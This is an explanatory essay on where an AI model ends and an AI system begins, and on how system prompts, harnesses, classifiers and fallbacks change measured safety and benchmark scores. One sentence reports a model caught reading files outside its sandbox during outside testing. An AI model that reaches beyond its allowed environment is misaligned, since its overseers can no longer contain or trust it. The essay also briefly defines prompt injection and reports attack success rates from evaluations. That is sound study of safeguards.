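# Model or System: What Should Carry the Version Number and the Safety Assessment of an AI Product

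## What are an AI model and an AI system, and where is the line between them?

An AI model is the part of an AI product that comes out of training. In the neural networks behind today's chat assistants, it consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and an architecture, the calculations that apply them to an input. An AI system is the larger assembly that a person uses. It contains one or more models and everything around them that shapes what the person receives, including the provider's standing instructions, programs that inspect requests and answers, tools such as search engines, and the software that connects these parts.

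People often use "model" and "system" interchangeably. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies package filters and standing instructions with the weights and sell the whole as a "model". The European Union's AI Act places separate duties on the providers of models and of systems, so a regulator has to know which of the two a company has altered. Customers need to know this too, but if the version number covers only the weights, it won't change when the provider rewrites the instructions.

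### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small web shop opens a chat assistant and asks whether a newly reported security flaw affects her server software, and how to patch it. The assistant in this example is an invented composite. Real products order the steps differently and may lack some of them.

Before her question reaches the model, it passes through a harness, the software that feeds the model its context and tools and runs it through a task. The harness builds a longer text around the question. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains the provider's or developer's instructions and covers such things as tone, today's date, subjects to handle with care and the available tools. Earlier turns of the conversation come next, followed by the question. The model receives all of this as one sequence.

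Before the model runs, the request goes through a classifier, a separate program that inspects requests or answers and can block or redirect them. It may be a list of fixed rules or a small trained model that produces a score, which the product compares with a threshold set by the provider. Shop owners and intruders may ask about security flaws in much the same words, so the choice of threshold matters a good deal. Here the score is below the threshold, and the request goes on. If the provider lowers the threshold tomorrow, the same question may be stopped here, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

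The request now reaches a router, the component that decides which model handles a request or how much computation it gets. A provider may run a small, cheap model beside a large, slow one, and the router can send greetings to the small one and technical questions to the large one. A router can also use a single model and vary how long that model works before it answers. The shop owner's question goes to the large model.

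That model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the weights and architecture turn the text so far into a score for every possible next token, and sampling settings govern how the software picks one. The best-known setting is temperature, written T. If token *i* has score *z_i*, the software gives it the probability exp(*z_i*/T) divided by the sum of exp(*z_j*/T) over all candidates *j*. For three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent at T = 1, and about 87, 12 and 2 percent at T = 0.5. The scores come from the model, but the provider or developer can change the temperature without any training.

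The flaw is newer than the training data, so the weights contain no information about it. The model writes a request for a web search in a format that the harness recognizes. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. In a related technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches relevant passages from a database and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Either way, the answer depends on documents outside the training data.

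A second classifier inspects the draft answer and flags a paragraph that resembles instructions for exploiting the flaw. The product could return an error message or use a fallback, which means sending a request to a second model when a classifier blocks the first model or it is unavailable. If the product uses the fallback, the second model writes a more general reply, advising the shop owner to find out which version the server runs and install the vendor's update. She reads this under the same product name and, unless the provider adds a notice, cannot tell that another model wrote it.

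The large model might also have declined by itself, because its developer had trained it to avoid certain details. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) distinguish guardrails trained into the model from guardrails outside it, and stress the importance of the outside ones. A user sees a refusal either way, but an engineer who wants to change it has to retrain the model in the first case and edit a rule or a threshold in the second.

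Her answer therefore came from two models, two classifiers, a router, a system prompt, a set of sampling settings and a search engine, each as it was that afternoon. A configuration is the state of all these parts at one time.

Systems built this way existed before chat assistants. In its framework for classifying AI systems, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2022), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many governments borrow, described the vast majority of deployed systems as composites of several linked models. Its example was Google Photos. When a user searches by date, a lookup designed by people reads the upload date or the date in the photo's metadata, and the lookup itself uses no AI model. When the user types "flowers" into the same search box, an AI model matches pictures to the word.

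### A definition that draws the line

Before proposing their own definitions, Sun and colleagues reviewed how others had defined the two terms. They searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onward in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym, and kept 37 of the 896 papers they found. They also manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards, technical and policy documents, with the European Union, the United States and China as the main jurisdictions.

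Across both searches, Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of AI models. These counts are rough because they did not remove definitions that turned up in both searches, limited the academic search to English, and could read some paywalled standards only in excerpts. Still, a gap of nearly two to one is wide. The definitions of models were also less complete. Many described a model only by its place inside a system, or defined a subtype such as "general-purpose AI model" without first defining a model. Sun and colleagues attribute this to AI governance's long focus on systems. Lawmakers who want to know where a model ends therefore have less to draw on.

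They define the terms at two levels. Conceptually, a model is a computational construct that makes inferences from inputs and forms the reasoning or knowledge core of a system, while a system takes inputs from a physical or virtual environment and produces outputs that influence such an environment. The operational definitions are meant for sorting real components and cover only contemporary neural networks. Under these definitions, a model is the trained parameters (their term for the weights) and the architecture, in the sense of "the computational specification necessary to use them for inference". A system is one or more models, an interface that takes input from an environment and returns output to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

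So a file of weights on a disk, with the code that describes its architecture, is a model. Connecting it to a text box makes a minimal system. The AI Act's recitals likewise give a user interface as an example of what a model needs to become a system. Sun and colleagues cite a different view from a 2024 paper by Sharkey and colleagues, which allows a model to count as a system when it has no other system parameters around it. On the 2026 definition, the model is always only part of the system. Any change to the model is then also a change to the system, but a provider can change the system without changing the model.

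Sun and colleagues began with three criteria, drawn from the OECD's wording, for deciding which components are part of the model: the component is core to making inferences, its parameters change while the developer builds the model, and they usually stay fixed after deployment. They then reduced these to two criteria, requiring that something be a component of the system and that it consist of trained parameters.

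| Part of the product | Inside the model? | Inside the system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Training sets them, inference needs them, and they usually stay fixed after deployment |
| Architecture (the exact graph of calculations) | Yes | Yes | Weights cannot produce an output without it |
| System prompt | No | Yes in the text of Sun and colleagues, no in their tables | It has no trained parameters; the tables treat it as an input to the model |
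| Retrieval database | No | Yes, if the provider builds it into the product | It holds data, not trained parameters |
| Temperature | No | As a configuration choice, not as a component | It is a setting that anyone in control of the deployment can change |
| Input and output filters | No if they follow fixed rules, "maybe" if trained | Yes | Only some filters contain trained parameters |
| Fine-tuning | The process is not a component, but a trained adapter is part of the model | Yes, for the adapter | An adapter consists of trained parameters that adjust the model |
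| User's question | No | No | It is data that arrives from outside at run time |

Architecture contains no trained parameters, so it fails the shortened test. Sun and colleagues still include it under the conceptual definition, arguing that a model must be able to make inferences and parameters alone cannot. They also place the training data on the model's side of the line, because it shaped the weights, and data that the product fetches at run time on the system's side.

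### Where the test strains

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on narrower data. Fine-tuning all the weights clearly changes the model. Less resource-intensive methods such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called an adapter. Where a layer multiplies its input by a large matrix *W*, the adapted layer uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices that hold the newly trained numbers. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix *W* contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for that layer contains 65,536.

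Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model, since it adjusts the model's parameters and nobody uses it alone. This leaves open how many models there are when a provider attaches a different adapter to the same frozen base for each of a dozen customers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions do not determine whether a modification yields a new model or an updated version of the old one. They raise the same doubt about a developer who keeps every weight but replaces the activation function, a simple mathematical step between the layers.

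In a mixture-of-experts model, the network contains many blocks of weights called experts, and a learned gate activates only a few of them for each token. Sun and colleagues treat the whole network as one model rather than counting each expert separately. The most important part of their test is the rule that trained parts belong to one model when they work together on a single inference and cannot perform it separately. The rule also distinguishes this internal gate from the product router in the walk-through, although engineers use the word "routing" for both. The shop owner's large model and fallback model can each answer a question without the other, so they are two models in one system.

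The same rule helps with trained classifiers, on which Sun and colleagues are inconsistent. In their component tables, they say that a filter with trained parameters may be part of the model, but when discussing regulation they call output filters and guardrails system-level components. It helps to ask separately whether the classifier is a model and whether it is part of the model that writes the answers. A trained classifier produces its output without using the chat model, so it is a model in its own right, outside the chat model but inside the system. Sun and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but it follows from what they wrote about experts and adapters.

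Their treatment of the system prompt is also inconsistent. In the text, a prompt that the provider stores as part of the deployment can be a core component of the system, but in the tables it is only an input. This doesn't affect what counts as the model, because a prompt has no trained parameters under either reading. For the system, the text must be the better guide. If the prompt were only an input, a provider could rewrite every instruction and claim that the system was unchanged, which hardly fits a definition that includes the configuration.

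The system's outer boundary is less settled than its inner one. Sun and colleagues do not decide whether an agent's tools belong to the system, or whether the data behind a retrieval tool does. A provider's own database is a fairly easy case, but the open web, which the shop owner's assistant searched, is much harder. If web pages count as part of the system, it changes every minute and no two people ever use the same one, but if they are left out, no version number can cover a good part of what shaped the answer she got.

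### How the OECD's wording moved

Sun and colleagues trace much of the confusion to a group of texts that descend from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In its 2009 edition, a model is an agent's picture of how the world works. An agent that cannot see into a closed fridge, for example, uses its model to predict that the food inside is going bad, and another part of the agent chooses what to do about it. The OECD's expert group adopted this scheme in 2019, and the group's definitions then passed into international standards, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the AI Act.

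In 2019 the OECD's experts defined a model as an "actionable representation of all or part of the external environment" of a system. They used a separate term, "operational logic", for whatever turns the system's inputs into outputs. The text of the 2022 framework still described a model as a representation, but its diagram put "AI model" where "operational logic" had been. In that diagram, the system's inputs go straight into the model, and the model's outputs go straight back into the world.

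With the line drawn that way, the model is nearly the same thing as the system. Sun and colleagues object that in a recommendation service, a model estimates what a user likes, but other components gather live data and insert paid promotions, so the final list is not the model's output. The OECD itself blurs the line in the framework's worked example, which describes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, as a "large, pre-trained language model" in one paragraph and "a general purpose AI system" in the next.

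Member countries approved the next revision of the definition of a system in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum the following March. Under the new wording, a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The memorandum also describes a model as a core component that a system uses to make inferences, so it is unclear whether the system or the model does the inferring. Sun and colleagues found several further senses of "model" in the memorandum, including the old sense of a representation, any function from inputs to outputs, such as a decision tree, and the policy of an agent that maps situations to actions without any picture of the world. The textbook's scheme did not count such a policy as a model.

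Some of this drift followed changes in the technology. After its initial training, GPT-3 can be called a model of the text it learned from. Later fine-tuning makes it a less accurate model of that text, since it produces less offensive language than the text contains, but the industry still calls it a model. The older sense of the word no longer fit what people were building. The OECD was also writing a non-binding recommendation, and its memorandum expressly leaves liability aside. The loose wording becomes a problem when legislators use it in rules that give one company the duties of a model provider and another those of a system provider.

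Sun and colleagues repair the 2024 text rather than replace it, which makes their version easy to fit into existing law. Their operational definition is precise but narrower in scope, since it does not try to cover systems that follow hand-written rules. They still expect their framework to remain usable for at least five to ten years. For the chat products behind most current disputes, it draws the clearest line available, at least on the model side, where the weights are.

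### Two questions for one product

Sun and colleagues regard the boundary between model and system as a way to ensure that some identifiable party is responsible for each obligation, and they would revise or drop it if it stopped doing so. The boundary does not by itself determine what anyone on either side of it should do.

For the shop owner's answer, the units that could carry the name and version number include the large model's weights, the fallback model's weights, and the whole configuration that was running when she pressed the key. A label on the weights is stable and easy to assign, but it wouldn't show that the threshold had been lowered or the prompt rewritten. Labeling the whole configuration would record both changes, though the label might change several times a day.

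The other question is which unit should undergo the safety assessment. Xia and colleagues give an example from driving, where testing the model that recognizes objects during parking does not establish that the car is safe, because the car must also maneuver precisely and avoid obstacles. The assessed unit need not carry the version number. A company could number its weights and test its whole product, or do the reverse.

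## How much can behavior change while the weights stay the same?

A label or safety assessment that covers only the weights is enough if the rest of the system makes little difference to behavior. Measuring that difference requires keeping the weights fixed, changing another part of the system and repeating the same test. Developers and outside researchers published several such comparisons in 2026 and found gaps ranging from under two to eighty percentage points.

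### A system prompt and harmful requests

The clearest safety figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with identical weights and different safeguards. Anthropic ran the tests below without the safeguards that differ between them, so one set of results covers both. The figures are for the previous release, since Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists successors to both products from November 2026.

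The main test consisted of single requests that were harmful or clearly broke Anthropic's usage policy. They covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, including English, Arabic and Korean. Anthropic counted the share of answers that did not help with the harm, which it calls the harmless response rate. It also measured over-refusal, the share of prompts the model declined in a parallel set that was sensitive in subject but appropriate to answer.

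Anthropic ran both sets of requests in two settings. In one, the requests went to the model through the API (application programming interface), which developers use to connect their own software to a model, with no system prompt. In the other, they went to claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat site, with a near-final version of the launch system prompt. Fable 5.1 reasoned through each request before answering in both settings, so the reasoning option does not explain the gap.

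| Model | Harmless rate, API | Harmless rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Adding the system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failure rate on the harmful requests from 5.33 percent to 0.47 percent, without Anthropic training the model any further.

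The failures are milder than "harmful" suggests. Anthropic graded conservatively, and many of the answers it flagged discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose, then explained how to make an injection safer, which some drug counselors would call good advice. So part of the prompt's effect is probably to move the model toward Anthropic's stricter view of such cases.

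The order of the models changes too. On the API, Fable 5.1 comes last of the four, 1.67 points behind Opus 5. On claude.ai it is 0.99 points ahead of Opus 5 and nearly tied with Fable 5 for first. Both gaps to Opus 5 are larger than the error margins, so a customer choosing the safer of these two models would pick a different one depending on which column she read. Anthropic traces most of the API gap to requests about illegal substances, a problem that the claude.ai prompt substantially reduces. Opus 5 gained less from its prompt, and its failures fell by a factor of only 2.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later, again reports a slightly lower harmless rate than Opus 5's, mainly because of illegal substances.

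The prompt has a drawback, since all four models refused more benign requests on claude.ai than on the API. The Fable 5.1 figures amount to 486 fewer harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests and 34 more mistaken refusals per 10,000 benign ones. Harmful requests are presumably much rarer than benign ones, however, and if they make up less than about 6.5 percent of sensitive traffic, the mistaken refusals the prompt adds outnumber the harmful answers it prevents. A provider may still want the prompt, because a mistaken refusal usually does less damage than a harmful answer, but that is a policy judgment that can't be settled by examining the weights.

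The effects were larger and less consistent in longer conversations. In these tests, an older Claude model simulated the user, following a persona, goals and tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 passed 60 percent of suicide and self-harm conversations on the API and 94 percent on claude.ai. For child safety, the pass rate was 84 percent on the API and 100 percent on claude.ai. For election integrity, it was 90 percent on the API and 88 percent on claude.ai, a difference well within the margin of error.

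The margins are wide (14 points either way on the 60 percent), and each topic has its own grading rubric, so scores are not comparable across topics. The direction of the change within a topic is still informative. Before launch, Anthropic added text to the claude.ai prompt to steer the model away from describing self-harm as effective, and the prompt already instructed the model not to suggest substitutes that involve physical discomfort. A prompt may well help most where the people who wrote it have foreseen a particular problem.

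Neither column measures the full product, because Anthropic tested both settings without its production safeguards, such as real-time probes and offline monitoring and investigation. Someone who uses Fable 5.1 on claude.ai therefore has more protection than 99.53 percent implies, and may also meet more refusals than 0.34 percent implies. The API column doesn't quite match what API customers get either, since production safeguards apply there too and many developers write their own system prompt, as Anthropic urges them to do. A developer who doesn't write one will be closer to the left-hand column than to the figures for claude.ai.

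### Context management in ARC-AGI-3

The largest gap is in capability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, an AI benchmark nonprofit. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. The score measures a model's use of actions against a human baseline, so 60 percent does not mean the model finished 60 percent of the games.

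In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, through two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. These scores come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, but the full results allow a comparison at equal effort.

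| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter harness scores 36 points higher than the Standard harness at maximum effort and 80 points higher at low effort. Across effort levels, scores vary by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only three in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize publishes single runs rather than averages, so the difference between 98.4 and 98.6 percent may be chance, as may the odd dip at low effort. The gap between the harnesses appears at all six effort levels and is much too large to be chance. The Provider Adapter run at maximum effort also cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the Standard run.

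The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, and the harnesses differ in what they give back to it. The Standard harness lets the model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter also returns the model's private reasoning from earlier requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation grows long, the Provider Adapter replaces the history with a summary (compaction).

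In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this matters, using the games of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, and it had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize, which does not, found an even larger gap in the same direction in its own runs with Astra.

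ARC Prize nevertheless treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test. This harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve each game, and leaves the model to decide what to write down. The foundation also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should manage under these conditions. The Decoder reported when the benchmark came out that the foundation wants to measure the model's own intelligence and exclude the human ingenuity that goes into a task-specific harness. In testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game for which people had hand-built a harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar game.

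The Duke result is evidence against harnesses tailored to one game, but only weak evidence against the Provider Adapter, whose features are general. OpenAI, however, argues that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. On that view, the Standard harness tests Sol and Astra in a condition that OpenAI advises its customers to avoid.

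Both arguments are sound, but they serve different purposes. Someone comparing Astra's weights with a rival's needs the same harness for both, or the score will partly reflect the quality of each company's context management. Someone planning to build a product on OpenAI's recommended settings learns more from the Provider Adapter results. ARC Prize now reports both, with labels.

Labels matter because people quote the numbers without them. OpenAI's launch post gave Astra's score as 99.9 percent. Press coverage, including that of the technology site TNW, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, a Standard harness score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later corrected the comparison. Astra's Standard harness score is 62.7 percent, still eight times Sol's. Astra is much better than Sol, but comparing scores from different harnesses also attributes the harness's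 contribution to the model. TNW also reports that a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

### The same questions through ChatGPT and the API

Outside researchers can't see inside a product, but they can compare two ways of reaching the same model. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to the ChatGPT website and to OpenAI's API, each with web search on and off. The model was GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default for logged-out ChatGPT users.

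They drew 198 questions from BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes, and 203 from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. They ran each question three times in each of the four settings and collected all 4,812 responses within one week to limit the effect of product changes. They deliberately kept each route's default setup, so the API requests carried no system prompt, while the website applied whatever prompt, moderation and interface behavior OpenAI had given it.

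| Benchmark | Route | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | API | 81.9% | 77.8% |
| BBQ | ChatGPT website | 79.1% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | API | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| SafetyBench | ChatGPT website | 85.9% | 84.4% |

With search off, the website was a little less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. Search lowered accuracy in every case, most of all for the API on SafetyBench, where the website became the more accurate of the two. These gaps are small for the sample, which Encarnación and colleagues sized to detect a statistically small effect, meaning seven or eight points at these accuracy levels. Repeating each question helps, but the BBQ gaps between the website and the API are not statistically significant.

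On SafetyBench, the website and the API differed in accuracy. With search off, the website's odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 0.53 times the API's on the same question (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.92). With search on, they were 2.15 times the API's (1.29 to 3.59). Encarnación and colleagues interpret the 0.53 to mean that the website was "roughly half as likely" to be correct. That misreads an odds ratio, since the website's accuracy was 85.9 percent and the API's was 88.5 percent.

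Answers vary between runs even when the route stays the same. On BBQ without search, two API runs of the same question disagreed 8.9 percent of the time, two website runs 10 percent, and an API run and a website run 13 percent. Changing the route therefore added about three points to disagreement that would have occurred anyway.

The text around the chosen option differed more. With search off, 39.1 percent of the API's SafetyBench responses contained only the option, compared with 1.5 percent on the website. Encarnación and colleagues also scored how close the explanations were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. Repeated API answers scored 0.80 and repeated website answers 0.86, but API answers compared with website answers scored only 0.63. With search on, only 4 percent of the web pages cited for a question by either route were cited by both. The researchers pooled each route's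 citations across runs before comparing them, so there is no baseline for how much the sources vary between runs, and some of the difference may be normal variation in search results.

Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail that works on one run and fails on the next is useless as a safety mechanism. This is the weakest part of their paper, because they saw six refusals in 4,812 responses, on four questions, which is too few to support a general claim.

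They acknowledge that the two benchmarks may not reveal differences in moderation, which is the most likely reason the gaps look so small next to Anthropic's. A system prompt can do little to change the answer to a multiple-choice question about safety, but it is written for cases like a request for help with something harmful. Benchmark scores can be nearly the same through both routes even when the two products respond quite differently to a person in distress.

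### Separating prompts, tools and context management

Anthropic's comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of a system prompt. The final snapshot of the weights was the same in both settings, and Anthropic attributes the improvement to the prompt. But it tested the prompt as a whole, so the results don't show which sentences produced the improvement or which caused the extra refusals.

The gap in ARC-AGI-3 comes from context management. Tools do not explain it, because ARC Prize gives models web search or code execution only when it declares them for a particular test. ARC Prize and OpenAI each changed retained reasoning and compaction together. OpenAI's account suggests that the two settings help in different ways, but it gives no score for either alone.

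The audit's search comparison is the best evidence on tools, because it tests each route with search on and off. Turning search on lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 7.9 points. This only made search available, and on BBQ just 32.2 percent of the API's answers then cited a source, so the effect of an actual search could be larger or smaller than the average. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run code, and it wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

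The ChatGPT website and the API differ at once in system prompt, moderation, interface behavior and any settings that OpenAI does not disclose. Even the claim that they share the same weights rests on OpenAI's statement that both use the same model. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a router, a fallback or a safety classifier, although the shop owner's request passed through all three.

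The separate effects also cannot be added together. Reasoning effort added 45 points in one harness and three in the other, and web search reversed the order of two routes to one model. Measuring how four parts interact requires testing every combination of on and off, or 16 configurations. At the audit's rate of 1,203 responses each, that is 19,248 responses, a modest number for a company that runs its own product. An outsider could not run this test, because the ChatGPT website has no switch for its system prompt or its moderation.

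## What do model cards and system cards describe?

Developers publish most of their safety results in documents called model cards or system cards. Despite the names, current documents don't divide neatly into model cards that describe the weights and system cards that describe the whole product, so anyone using a published figure first has to find out which parts of the product were running when the developer measured it.

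### Where the two labels come from

Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every trained model to come with a short document giving its version, intended uses, training and test data, and known limits. They worried mainly that a single accuracy figure can hide poor results for particular groups, so they asked developers to break results down by characteristics such as age and skin type. Their two sample cards describe a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores how toxic a comment is. Each program does one narrow job, so describing the model comes close to describing what a user gets.

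In 2022 Meta introduced system cards in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*, with a prototype for Instagram's feed ranking. The feed collects unseen posts from the accounts a user follows, estimates how much each will interest the user, and puts the posts in order. Several models and some ordinary software do this work. Meta argued that a card for each model would not explain how they operate together, and its prototype describes the ranking step by step.

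OpenAI published model cards for its text generators GPT-2 and GPT-3, then switched to the term "system card" in 2022 for DALL·E 2, an image generator. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) states that it often covers the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Yet its central comparison is between two sets of weights: an early version of GPT-4 and the launch version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned further to be helpful and harmless. Anthropic called its reports model cards until 2025, when it adopted "system card" with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

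The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, distinguished between the two documents in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024). It described model cards as disclosing a model's performance and context, and system cards as explaining how an entire system, often several models working together, performs a task. Developers are not required to use the terms this way, but the distinction is a fair standard for judging current cards. By that standard, a system card should let a shop owner trace how the product handles her question.

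### One name with several meanings

The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the source of the harmless-response rates in the previous section, is a good test of the label because the two products differ only in what surrounds the weights. Anthropic writes in the introduction that each section states which configuration it evaluated, and this information is usually in a sentence at the start of the section or a note under a table. The product names are a poor guide to the configuration because "Mythos 5.1" means different things in different parts of the card.

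| Part of the card | What "Mythos 5.1" refers to |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | The shared model with "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity |
| Introduction, on evaluations | The model with "no safeguards" |
| Cyber capability tests | The model through the API with safeguards off |
| Harmful requests in chat | API results without a system prompt, or either product where Anthropic draws no distinction |
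| Malicious requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | The model with Claude Code's system prompt and tools, without additional production safeguards |
| Audit of fallback behavior | The model with every classifier except the cyber ones, and no fallback |

Anthropic relaxes only certain domain-specific protections for the customers and researchers it approves for Mythos. In the fallback audit, the remaining classifiers could still stop a Mythos conversation. "No safeguards" therefore describes a laboratory setup that has the same name as the product these users get.

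The rule for the chat tests also isn't followed consistently. Anthropic says that where it distinguishes the names, Mythos 5.1 means the API without a system prompt and Fable 5.1 means claude.ai with one. But the main table of harmful requests puts both settings in a row labeled Fable 5.1, and the table of longer election conversations puts both in a row labeled Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 isn't generally available on claude.ai, and a note explains that the claude.ai score in its row came from Fable 5.1. A careful reader can still tell from the column headings what each number means, so the inconsistency is a minor problem.

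The discrepancy is larger in the executive summary, where Anthropic credits both products with the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released. According to the section on cyber tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across all the tests and handed the work to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on these tasks, and Anthropic concludes that it gives no uplift over that model. The summary's claim is true of the weights but not of the public product. Anthropic reports no cyber capability results for Fable 5.1 and instead refers readers to the Opus 4.8 card.

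Anthropic also describes one incident under both names. During outside testing, a partner caught the model reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic calls the model Mythos 5.1 in the summary and Fable 5.1 in the alignment section, so readers can't tell from the name which safeguards were in place, though they should be able to.

Anthropic has mixed up the names before. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi's review of the successor card, uses "Mythos" by default and "Fable" only when the difference matters. This works well because most of the review is about the weights.

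### What Anthropic ran in each test

Sorting the card's risk and safety tests by the parts involved gives a better picture than sorting them by product name.

| Tests | Weights | Parts added around them |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical risk | Final model for tests on novel weapons; mostly an earlier "helpful-only" variant for the rest | Web search and research tools for human testers |
| Cyber capability | Final model | Benchmark harnesses; safeguards off |
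| Cyber safeguards | Final model | Classifiers |
| Harmful requests in chat | Final model | None, or the claude.ai system prompt |
| Malicious coding requests | Final model | Claude Code's system prompt and tools |
| Simulated influence campaigns | Helpful-only variant | A harness with a simulated social media environment |
| Prompt injection | Final model, with older models as fallback | Classifiers and harnesses; extra probes on and off |
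| Main alignment audit | Final model | Various test harnesses and system prompts, not those of a particular product |
| Smaller alignment audit | Final model, with older models as fallback for Fable 5.1 | Classifiers |

A helpful-only variant is a version of the model with its harmlessness training removed or reduced. Anthropic has good reason to test it, since testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses to help with a weapons task. But the variant's weights differ from those that customers use, and some of the most alarming and most reassuring results in the card come from it. These include a score of 29.5 out of 32 on influence campaigns, which the fully trained model refused to take part in.

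Outside evaluators can also receive a different version from the one released. thezvi reports that METR, an evaluation nonprofit, received an early version of the newer Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. METR's findings therefore probably err on the side of caution about this risk, but they aren't measurements of the released model.

Both companies give similar reasons for leaving safeguards out. Anthropic considers the underlying model's capability most relevant to its cyber risk assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's tests of harmful requests omit safeguards to ensure that the model's own behavior meets its safety bar.

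The prompt injection tests come closest to testing what a customer uses. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey it. Anthropic left its blocking classifiers on during these tests, and when one fired, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. In one set of coding tests, 9.26 percent of attack attempts against "Fable 5.1" succeeded, but that figure mostly reflects Opus 4.8, which answered 95 percent of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and none of the attacks in those requests succeeded.

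So a row labeled with one model's name mostly measures another model, which makes the result fair for the system but misleading for the named model's weights. The coding scenarios in this test were unusually likely to set off the cyber classifier, and the share that fell back was only 10 percent when the agent operated a computer through its screen. Neither figure measures how often fallback happens in ordinary use.

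A companion test of web browsing has the opposite problem. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks, and reports that attacks succeeded 2.64 percent of the time without safeguards and zero percent with its strongest set. Anthropic notes that the unprotected configuration does not exist in the product, because Cowork always checks incoming material for injected instructions. It switched the checks off to see what they contribute. The comparison is useful to engineers, but the figure without safeguards does not apply to Cowork customers.

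The alignment section covers the model in much more depth than the system. For its main audit, in which AI investigators probe the model in invented scenarios, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations per model. It ran about 720 for the audit of "the full system", with classifiers and fallback switched on. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it inferred that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model was the same. By September, it had used the system audit to measure the difference for Fable 5.1, which was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. The gap is small enough that "similar" was a reasonable guess, though few people would have predicted that the product with more safeguards would be less aligned.

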